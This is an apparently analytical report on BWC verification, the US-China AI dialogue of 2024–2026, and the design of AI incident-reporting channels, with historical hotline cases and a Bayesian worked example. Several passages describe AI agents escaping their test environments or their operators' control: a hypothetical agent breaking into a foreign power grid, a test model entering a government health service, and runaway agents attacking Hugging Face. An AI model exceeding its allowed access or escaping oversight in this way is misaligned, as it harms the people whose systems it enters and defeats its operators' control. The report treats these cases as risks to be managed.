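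According to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, the main limit is that software cannot create a verification regime to which the members have not agreed. It can help them collect and compare information, but that is not enough. Suppose that the world has 10,000 relevant facilities, five of which are secretly making weapons, and that a very good system catches four of the five and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the innocent ones. It would produce about 104 suspects, of which 100 would be innocent. Finding the four guilty ones would require visits, which no member has to allow. Without visits, a government could pick the names it liked from the list and use them as Russia used its documents in 2022.

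Fluegel argued that diplomats should worry less about the technology and treat the speech as a rare sign of American interest. That was sensible advice, but there has been little sign of that interest in the negotiations. Although the State Department says it is trying to build a system, the only working paper before the working group in August 2026 came from Iran and concerned attacks on medical and biological facilities.

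The group has moved forward on its own. CBW Events reports that by February 2026 the group's members had agreed that the 2027 review conference should set up a further group on compliance and verification. The United States wanted the new group to look only at the articles that ban biological weapons and require states to destroy or convert them. Others wanted it to cover more of the convention, in some cases including its promises of scientific cooperation. In August the United States also raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding", while Russia pressed the existing group to consider its earlier proposal that members report their military laboratories abroad. The proposal continues the argument about Ukraine. Russia, China and the United States all say they favour verification, but each favours a version that at least one of the others dislikes.

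By the end of August, negotiators had agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft report, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). This figure overstates their progress, because every agreed paragraph is provisional until the members adopt the whole text, and any member can block it. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, warned that without agreement the process "risks imploding". UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* lists the last session for 7-11 December 2026. If that session succeeds and the review conference then approves the result, the members will have a new forum for negotiating verification, but they will still have no right to inspect laboratories.

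## The US-China government talks on AI

The United States and China have recently reached more agreements on AI than on space or biology, though modest ones. Their officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and six months later the two presidents declared that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The next official talks came more than two years after the Geneva meeting. In September 2026 the governments agreed on a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They promised another session for November, but by early December there seems to have been no public report that it took place.

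| Date and place | Who led | Firmest public result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023, Woodside, California | Presidents Biden and Xi | A promise of government talks |
| 14 May 2024, Geneva | US National Security Council and State Department; Chinese Foreign Ministry | Meeting held |
| 16 November 2024, Lima | Biden and Xi | Shared position on nuclear weapons |
| 13–15 May 2026, Beijing | Presidents Trump and Xi | A promise of government talks |
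| 20 September 2026, New York | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng | Meeting held; outline of a dialogue and an incident channel |
| 23–25 September 2026, Washington | Trump and Xi | A promise of the channel and a November session |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | Shared position on military AI, according to Bessent |

### From Woodside to Lima

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their governments would discuss the risks of advanced AI. Officials needed six months to arrange the first meeting, in Geneva. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. Four other Chinese bodies, including the science and industry ministries, took part in a supporting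 role, according to Geopolitechs' May 2026 newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

The two governments apparently wanted different things from the meeting. Washington sent specialists in technology and national security and treated the talks as a way to manage specific risks. Beijing gave the lead to the diplomats who handle relations with the United States, rather than to the agencies that usually negotiate on AI. When China discussed military AI with Russia in November 2025, its arms control department led. Geopolitechs compares the Chinese approach to earlier climate talks, which dealt with a technical subject but also helped steady the wider relationship.

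In Geneva the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, above all the export controls on chips. China also wanted the UN to play the central role in writing global rules, which the United States declined to endorse. Both sides described the talks as constructive, but they issued no joint statement and announced no project.

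The Lima statement was more specific. At the Asia-Pacific summit there, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs describes this as the first time the two countries' leaders had formally ruled out letting AI decide on a nuclear strike. The United States gave up little, since it had already made a similar promise on its own in 2022.

The statement covers the decision but not the information behind it. Suppose warning software mistakes a satellite launch for a missile attack and recommends retaliation, and a president with a few minutes to decide approves it. A human made the decision, so the government has kept its promise, even though the error came from the software. Neither side can inspect the other's command systems, so neither could easily find out if the other broke the promise.

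Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing has proposed going further. Sun thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and wants the two governments to agree on "red lines" and on detailed ways to assess and control the risks. Sun also wants Russia, Britain and France to join the commitment.

It is unclear how much the Geneva meeting contributed to the Lima statement. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), a newsletter article that also reports Sun's proposals, attributes the statement to the Geneva dialogue. That is plausible, because officials who had already met could more easily draft a sentence for their presidents. But the main public evidence is that the statement came after the meeting, and the presidents might have agreed to it without the meeting.

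### Two years without talks, then a summit in Beijing

The two governments had agreed to a second round of talks, but their officials did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026. After Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration showed little interest in discussing AI safety, and the two sides argued mainly about chips and computing power.

New models seem to have helped revive the idea. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities. In a television interview, Bessent mentioned Mythos and announced that the two countries would discuss "guardrails". Researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank in Beijing, cited Mythos in a 13 May essay as an example of rapidly advancing capabilities. Both countries had reason to worry about what criminals might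 do with such a model, whichever country it came from.

Trump and Xi discussed AI during Trump's visit to Beijing that week. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had not yet formally announced the agreement. Trump had told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails, but that it was hard for competitors to agree on them.

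Bessent was more enthusiastic and counted the planned AI talks among the three most important achievements of the visit. He thought they could start within four to eight weeks, but they started after about eighteen. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that the risks of the most advanced models and the protection of intellectual property would top the AI agenda when Xi visited Washington in September. Chinese commentators quoted in the article suspected that the Americans wanted talks because they feared losing the AI race. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai.

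### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade consultations. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that Bessent told CNBC the two sides had agreed on a formal AI dialogue that would include an emergency line for AI safety incidents.

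Xi arrived in Washington three days later. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi called at the White House for safeguards on AI while Trump resisted new curbs. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump's trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments" from the summit. Greer's description was fair, since Bessent and He had already worked out the main points in New York and the presidents only had to endorse them.

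The White House published its account late on Friday 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council published its own text on Saturday. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages on AI, each only a few lines long.

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
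| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

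Apart from the name, the passages are so similar that officials probably negotiated the wording together, whereas in May the two governments' accounts barely overlapped. The evidence for the dialogue and the channel is therefore stronger than for most results of these summits. Both governments also call the November session the "next" exchange, which suggests that they counted New York as the first.

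The difference in dates is small. A session in October would have met the American deadline but not the Chinese one, and a session in November would have met both.

The two governments also differed on what to call the technology. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, although researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems that far exceed human ability. The White House announced in a fact sheet that the two sides had agreed to use the new term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) and *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (Yonhap, 2026). But the Chinese government wrote "AI" in the matching passage, published a day later. Xinhua also used "AI" in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

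As long as Washington uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, the two governments are talking about the same thing, but the difference in terms could still cause trouble. If criminals used an ordinary chatbot to help shut down a port, Chinese officials might expect a call about an "AI incident", while an American official who took "super intelligence" literally might see no reason to call. A short list of reportable incidents would solve the problem, but the governments have not published one. The dispute over the name is also a reason to be cautious about later American reports of what Xi agreed to.

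CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, outside AI, the governments said they would speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts told CBS that the summit had produced no major breakthrough but that its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) reports that the most difficult questions, including Taiwan and competition over technology, remained unresolved.

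### Shenzhen and the missing November session

After the New York meeting, Bessent said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and the incident channel. He repeated the plan in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two countries would keep competing but had to work together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings. The Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November was the natural occasion for the meeting.

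The session was still pending on 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) appeared. On 24 November, five days after Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen, the Chinese news outlet Caixin published a commentary by Gilad Abiri whose caption still described the next dialogue as set for November. There is no known list of participants or result. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may decide to count the presidents' conversation as the exchange. Otherwise, the two governments missed the first date they had set.

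Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed it was good to have guardrails, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). That claim is vague, and the September texts set no limits on what either country may build or use. They provide only for an exchange of views and a way to report incidents. Trump had also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

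Bessent made a more precise claim on 20 November, after returning to Washington. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him saying the presidents agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Such an agreement would go much further than the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons.

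But later in the interview Bessent gave a narrower version, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general who orders an attack and lets a swarm of drones choose its own targets would comply with this version, because a human launched the operation. The general would probably violate the broader version, because software would be making military decisions without anyone involved. The narrower version also leaves "major" undefined.

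The report quotes no agreed text and no Chinese official. The joint declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin agreed to on the same day does not mention AI. Xi had spoken in Washington of keeping AI under human control, so some agreement on the principle is believable. But without a Chinese statement or a written text, the evidence for that agreement is one side's account of a private conversation.

Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the summit of the G20, a group of major economies, in Miami. AsiaOne lists only trade business for that meeting. The two sides still had to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each other and decide what would happen to their tariff truce. They could hold an AI session alongside the meeting, as in New York, but the tariff talks would leave less time for it.

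### The three-way declaration

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and issued a short, four-point joint text, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) reproduces in full. The three countries committed to reforming the UN and planned to increase supplies of refined fuel. They declared that the International Criminal Court, which has issued an arrest warrant for Putin, must not abuse its jurisdiction. They also reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

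The declaration does not mention AI, outer space or biological weapons. Having all three presidents in the same villa was an unusual opportunity for governments that wanted three-way talks on these subjects, but they did not use it. The nuclear paragraph would also have been an obvious place to bring Russia into the Lima commitment, as Sun had proposed, and this would have taken only one more sentence. There is no public evidence of whether anyone suggested it.

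The promise of a nuclear dialogue still has some value. China has consistently rejected three-way talks with the United States and Russia on cutting nuclear arsenals because its own is much smaller, but it has now agreed to discuss nuclear risks with both countries. Those talks could cover missile warning and the software that supports it.

In the declaration, the leaders state a shared position and promise a meeting, but they set no date. Reuters reports that Putin acknowledged the declaration set no ambitious goals and said nobody would be forced to comply with it. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, said the three countries would continue to coordinate at working level. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association in Washington, welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but called for "action on disarmament diplomacy".

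### What the officials plan to discuss

Bessent has described three main subjects for the AI dialogue: how to test advanced models before release, how to keep people in charge of them, and how to stop non-state groups from misusing them. After New York he added AI agents that escape their operators' control. He mentioned an attack by runaway agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and blamed OpenAI's management rather than the agents.

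Testing is probably the easiest subject to begin with. In the November speech, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange "best practices" for evaluating models. A government could explain how it tests whether a model can break into a computer network, including how much time and help the model gets, without revealing how any particular model performed. The other government could then judge what a claim that a model is "safe" means. Exchanging results would be more informative but would also reveal how capable each country's models are.

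An exchange of methods would not oblige any company to use them. Abiri argues in Caixin that the next subject worth discussing is what developers must do before releasing a system. That is a much larger step for Washington. Bessent said in May that all of the American companies' safety work had been voluntary, and Trump said in September that he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", according to Mills.

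The two governments share an interest in preventing misuse, because a criminal group with a powerful hacking model could attack either country. Bessent's original aim in May was to stop such models from spreading to non-state groups. But Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, and anyone can download and keep them. A strict agreement would therefore restrict Chinese companies more than American companies that keep their best models on their own servers.

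In May, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai accepted cooperation on cyberattacks, loss of control and incident reporting in *China-US launch AI dialogue*, but warned that AI security should not become an all-purpose excuse to treat open-source models and scientific exchange as threats. Cai also said China would not accept risk assessments that the United States had defined alone.

Another Chinese expert, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, calls a sweeping agreement unrealistic. She prefers narrow projects such as technical exchanges on testing, joint or parallel exercises, agreed terminology and a way to communicate about incidents. She particularly worries that one country might mistake a malfunction in the other's AI system for a deliberate attack. Her proposals are close to Bessent's list. Xiao and Cai do not speak for the Chinese government, but the overlap suggests that both governments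 would accept a limited agenda.

Neither September text on AI mentions chips. In Geneva, the Chinese side had complained about US chip controls, which limit how much computing power Chinese companies have for training models. In 2026 Washington handled the controls separately and kept tightening them. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence.

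Leaving chips out allows the two sides to discuss incidents without first settling their hardest dispute, but it also leaves China with a grievance. A China Daily editorial on 12 November accused Washington of contradicting itself by calling for AI cooperation while restricting technology exports. Bessent, by contrast, sees the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers already use. If Chinese officials come to think the dialogue is meant to preserve that lead, they will have less reason to share anything useful.

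The September passages on AI also omit intellectual property, which Asia Times had expected to be near the top of the agenda. American companies accuse Chinese rivals of copying their models' abilities by training on the models' answers. The accusation concerns commercial losses more than accidents, and raising it would make a meeting about shared dangers more hostile.

### From the Foreign Ministry to the Treasury

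The most senior participants in Geneva were a White House director, an acting State Department envoy and the head of a Chinese department. In New York they were a cabinet secretary and a vice premier, which gives the talks more authority. The vice premier, He Lifeng, ran China's economic planning agency until 2023 and now outranks the ministers for industry and science, whose departments had only a supporting role in the Geneva talks. If China agreed to pass on reports of AI incidents, those departments might have to collect them from Chinese companies.

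The trade consultations also give the two governments a regular occasion to discuss AI. Bessent and He already have to meet about tariffs, so neither government has to ask for a special meeting on AI or explain at home why it wants one. Bessent and He settled the outline of the dialogue on a Sunday, and the presidents approved it that week. By contrast, the second round that diplomats had planned after Geneva never took place.

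Talks between trade officials may also be less likely to be disrupted by military disputes. China suspended arms control talks in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. It has more to lose by suspending talks that could lower tariffs on its exports.

The drawback is that the AI talks now depend on the trade talks. A negotiator facing a trade deadline might drop an awkward question about an AI accident to keep the other side in a good mood. This could happen without a deliberate bargain linking the two subjects, and outsiders would probably never hear of it.

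Bessent also cannot offer China the looser chip controls it most wants, because the Commerce Department administers them, though Chinese negotiators can raise the issue with him. He had publicly described differences over the controls between his department and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, but played these down in November, saying that everyone was committed to following Trump's instructions.

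Expertise is another problem. Officials need engineers who can read a model's records to decide whether it has escaped human control, and intelligence analysts to judge whether a cyberattack came from a government or a faulty AI agent. Trade delegations could include such people. EconoTimes noted in mid-November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel.

The change is probably an improvement for the present agenda. Economic officials can arrange contacts, exchange testing methods and discuss criminal misuse, and they have kept discussing AI when security officials did not. But they are poorly placed to take the Lima statement further, since that would require officers who run nuclear command and missile-warning systems. The same applies to Bessent's claim of a limit on how the two armed forces may use AI, since a treasury secretary commands neither of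 them. Orders or published doctrine from the Pentagon and the Chinese defence ministry would be much better evidence that the limit exists.

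## How warning channels prevent misunderstanding

A warning can fail at any point between the first sign of trouble and the other government's answer. Washington and Moscow have spent sixty years building communication lines that guard against many of these failures. Washington and Beijing also have such lines, but Chinese officials have refused or ignored American calls during serious disputes. The AI incident channel that the two presidents endorsed in September 2026 has no published rules.

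### From detection to reply

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills, and the agent leaves the test network and enters the control system of a Chinese power company. Nobody in Washington ordered this. Chinese engineers see an intrusion from American addresses, and the US government wants to tell Beijing that it was an accident.

Someone on the American side has to notice an incident before the United States can warn anyone about it. The worry that no one will notice is realistic, since a model OpenAI was testing entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June 2026, according to EconoTimes. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached patient records.

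Detection can also produce false alarms. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) retells a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to write an intelligence report that spring. The intelligence report indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept it by force. China could not have sent a warning, because it did not know what the American software had produced. A channel therefore has to carry questions as well as warnings, though officers who believed the report might not have asked China about the ship for fear of alerting the crew.

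Officials who know of an accident may delay reporting it because the facts are incomplete or because an admission would embarrass their government. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government made no public announcement for more than two days, until after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation.

The message then has to reach the right people in the other country. In January 1995 scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who saw something that looked like a missile fired from a submarine. The alarm went up to President Yeltsin, whose aides activated the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike.

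Beijing must also be sure the message came from the US government. Software can now imitate an official's voice, so an attacker could call with a false reassurance during an intrusion. Codes that both governments exchanged beforehand protect against this much better than recognizing a voice does.

Even a genuine message may be a lie, and Chinese officials have to decide quickly whether to believe it. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI systems could make such judgements worse by speeding up escalation and flooding decision-makers with information. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University describes an even faster sequence, in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity and the other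 country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates. If this happens in seconds, a human-written message will arrive too late, so the two governments would have to build a pause into the defensive systems themselves.

Finally, Beijing has to reply. A bare acknowledgement lets the Americans stop trying other routes, and a question such as "Which machines did the agent reach?" helps both sides limit the damage. Without a reply, American officials cannot tell whether the Chinese are angry, suspicious or still looking for someone with authority to answer.

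### The lines between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct line the following June. The hotline, popularly imagined as a red telephone, was a pair of teleprinter links. The main link ran by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and the backup ran by radio through Tangier. Each side wrote in its own language, and the other side translated. Written text is slower than speech, but it gives the recipient time to think and leaves a record of the exact words.

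The hotline authenticated messages with coding tapes that each government delivered to the other through its embassy. Operators checked the line every hour by sending test passages, often from literature. The 1963 agreement required each side to keep the line working and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government, but it did not require the head of government to answer.

The hotline's first serious use came during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. The American end of the line was in the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had to have it connected to the White House while Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin waited. The two sides exchanged about twenty messages. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Soviet ships in the area could have mistaken the flights for the start of an American intervention.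 President Johnson used the hotline to explain where the planes were going and why, and Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president. Both governments wanted to avoid a clash, which made the explanation easier to accept.

In a September 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. They also promised notice if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, where this could create the same risk. If an incident involved a nuclear weapon, the side that owned it had to try to make it harmless. In less clear cases, either side could ask the other for information.

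Under these terms, each government still had to decide for itself whether an event could lead to war. But the terms gave an officer who saw interference with a warning satellite an agreed reason to call Moscow. The duty to report unexplained events was especially useful because it let the officer call before knowing the cause.

The hotline was for leaders and suited emergencies better than routine notices. In 1987 the US and Soviet governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened the next year in the State Department and the Soviet defence ministry. Officers staff them day and night and send short messages in fixed formats. Russia still promises to provide launch notices, which go through these centres.

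The traffic grew greatly under New START, which required notice of events such as a missile leaving its factory. The two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications from 2011 to early 2023, or nearly six a day. Most were routine, but they were useful partly for that reason. Officers who handle several messages a day quickly notice broken equipment and learn what normal activity looks like. Most of this traffic stopped after Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, although the centres stayed open.

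In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin extended the system to cover computer security. They agreed that technical teams would exchange information about malicious software, that the risk reduction centres would carry messages about serious cyber incidents, and that a direct telephone line would connect a White House official with a Russian security official. If an attack seemed to come from Russia, American officials could now ask about it before their government responded.

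The best-known use of the centres came on 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election, when the Obama administration warned Moscow against interfering in the vote. The Americans already believed that the Russian government was responsible for hacking political organisations, so they were making a threat rather than clearing up a misunderstanding. The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, later said that Moscow had answered the American questions and offered to publish the correspondence, but that Washington had refused.

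WikiLeaks kept publishing stolen emails until the election, but there is no public evidence that hackers changed any votes. Outsiders cannot tell whether the message helped prevent vote tampering. The episode shows that American officials could use the line to deliver an unwelcome message during a bitter dispute, which they have not always managed with Beijing.

### Calls that China did not answer

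On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed without permission on the island of Hainan. American diplomats telephoned Chinese officials for hours without reaching anyone who could discuss the incident. A direct line had linked the two presidents since 1998, but it did not produce a quick explanation. China held the 24 crew members for eleven days.

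The two defence ministries added their own telephone link in 2008. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina on 4 February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry said the United States had acted irresponsibly and had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

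The refusal had nothing to do with the equipment. American diplomats had already spoken to the Chinese embassy about the balloon, and China had said publicly that it was a civilian weather craft that had blown off course. Part of that account may have been true. That September, General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, said that winds had probably pushed the balloon off its path and that it had not collected intelligence over the United States, but he did not accept that it was a weather balloon. If the two militaries had talked early and compared flight data, they might have established which parts of the Chinese account were true.

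Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whose argument AsiaOne summarises, attributes much of the problem to hierarchy. Chinese officials do not want to talk to Americans until the top leadership has agreed on a response, which may take days, and junior officers cannot safely improvise. If Freeman is right, an official on duty needs advance permission to send a few harmless sentences, such as "We have received your message and are investigating", and a better telephone will not help much.

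Such permission is plausible, because China already exchanges launch notices with Russia. An officer who sends a routine notice does not have to decide anything about the relationship. A call after a collision is much harder to make, since it may imply guilt or weakness, and the leadership may want to show anger by staying silent.

### The AI incident channel

The United States proposed the AI incident channel at the New York talks on 20 September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it a "notification mechanism" for any situation that "rises up to a national security level from AI" (eNCA, *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China*, 2026). He presented it as a means of communication rather than anything like a treaty (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Beijing did not say at the time whether it accepted, but within a week both governments announced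 that they would set up a channel.

In November Bessent added that either government would be able to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models, EconoTimes reports. This and his stated aim of avoiding misunderstandings make the purpose reasonably clear, but most of the working rules are missing.

| Question | What American officials have said | What remains unstated |
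|---|---|---|
| Which incidents count? | Serious ones that reach a "national security level" | Any definition or list of examples |
| Whose incidents? | Each side reports on its own models | What happens with a model that anyone can download |
| Who runs the channel? | The two governments | The agencies, the staff and their hours |
| How fast? | Swiftly | Any deadline, for a first notice or a reply |
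| Must anyone send or answer? | Nothing specific | Whether either side has a duty to do so |

Bessent's phrase "national security level" gives engineers little help, because a senior official decides when an event has reached that level. In the power company example, Beijing might interpret what the American company considers a failed test as an attack on its electricity supply.

Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as summarised by EconoTimes, that the two countries need shared criteria for giving notice and a shared understanding of how to respond. The 1971 agreement offers a template for both. An AI version could require notice whenever a model enters another country's power, financial or military networks without permission, even if nobody yet knows why. It could also require the government responsible to try to stop the model, as the 1971 agreement did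 with weapons. It would have to assign responsibility for a published model that a criminal in a third country had modified.

The vagueness may suit Washington as well as Beijing. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. A duty to reply within an hour need not be a first step toward global governance, though it might look like one. The 1971 agreement bound two governments, created no international body and took effect on the day they signed it.

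Little further detail has appeared. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), on the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, reports that Xi called for stronger communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks, but it does not mention the channel. The presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, which might eventually cover the channel. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, suggested that both sides may prefer to begin with easier subjects such as farm trade.

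By early December neither government seems to have announced that the channel was working, so it is still a promise to create a standing procedure. The two governments have also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They have not explained how the two lines would work together if an AI system disrupted a military network.

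### Who should answer, and how they would know

The choice of who answers affects what a channel can do. Earlier lines and current proposals suggest four main designs.

| Design | Example | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' line | The 1963 hotline | Decisions that only a leader can make | Leaders may wait until they have a full position |
| Duty centres | The 1987 risk reduction centres | Fast notices in a fixed format | Officers know only what their own governments tell them |
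| Military line | Jiang's proposed hotline for AI incidents | Clashes involving armed forces or their networks | Either side may refuse calls during a dispute |
| Technical link | The 2013 exchange between computer security teams | Addresses, software samples and repairs | Engineers cannot speak for their government's intentions |

A duty centre with a technical link seems the best starting point for AI. Officers could send the first notice in minutes, and engineers could send the details while leaders decided what to do. Under Jiang's proposal, a government could report that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last option matters most in the first hour, when officials often do not yet know what happened.

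Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, points out that governments used the nuclear centres to report on their own weapons, whereas an AI centre would need information held by private companies. The US government mostly relies on companies to volunteer this information, and the public learned of some of the hacking incidents of 2026 only when companies reported them, in some cases months later. Al-Sayed, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, concludes that copying the nuclear centres would be pointless without regulating the companies.

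Al-Sayed identifies the most serious practical gap, which is that a duty officer in Washington cannot warn Beijing about an event that a company has not mentioned to anyone. But calling the channel "pointless" goes too far, because it could still help when the victim notices the event first and asks about it. American officials could then telephone the company.

One way governments could close the gap is to leave reporting voluntary but protect companies from lawsuits over what they report. This is easy to introduce, but a company that fears bad publicity may still keep quiet. A legal duty to report is firmer, provided the deadline is short enough. A California law signed in September 2025 gave large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Either deadline would be too long for a government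 trying to explain an intrusion that another country could already see.

Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 gave operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report attacks on important networks. Beijing might therefore learn quickly that a foreign AI agent had entered a Chinese power company's network. But the rules covered incidents on an operator's own network, so Beijing would not necessarily learn from them that a Chinese company's model had broken into a network abroad.

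Third, developers could connect their monitoring systems to a government office, which would receive an automatic alert when a model left its test environment. The office would learn of incidents sooner, but it would have to sort through false alarms and protect commercial secrets. Companies could also warn each other directly. Stanciuc cites a Nikkei report that the American side intended to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Engineers could then fix a fault before diplomats had agreed on a statement, but a message from a company does not show that its government was uninvolved.

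A minimum reporting rule would help under any of these arrangements. It could require companies to telephone a named office within an hour of learning that a model had entered an outside network, and to send a fuller account later. The first call would need to give only the time, the affected network and whether the model was still active.

### What a message is worth

Even a prompt and authentic message may not remove much doubt, because an attacker can also claim that an attack was an accident. Bayes' theorem, a standard rule for updating a probability, shows how much the claim should change the recipient's estimate of the chance that the attack was deliberate.

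Suppose China sees the AI-driven intrusion and puts the probability of a deliberate attack at 40 per cent. The United States then says that it was an accident. Chinese analysts think that an innocent American government would make such a claim 90 per cent of the time, and an attacking one 60 per cent of the time. The new probability is

P(attack | message) = pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

where *p* is the probability of an attack before the message, *a* is the chance that an attacker would send it and *b* is the chance that an innocent government would send it. Here that gives (0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9), or 0.24 / 0.78, which is about 31 per cent. The message has helped, but a frightened government might still retaliate at 31 per cent.

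If the Americans attach evidence that an attacker would supply only 10 per cent of the time, but an innocent government would supply 90 per cent of the time, the probability of an attack falls to about 7 per cent (0.04 / 0.58).

All of these inputs are illustrative, since nobody has a record of enough AI incidents to measure them. The same formula can show what happens with other assumptions:

| What China receives | Chance if innocent | Chance if attacking | New probability of attack |
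|---|---|---|---|
| A bare claim of an accident | 90% | 60% | 31% |
| A claim with good evidence | 90% | 10% | 7% |
| Good evidence that innocent governments often cannot collect in time | 30% | 10% | 18% |
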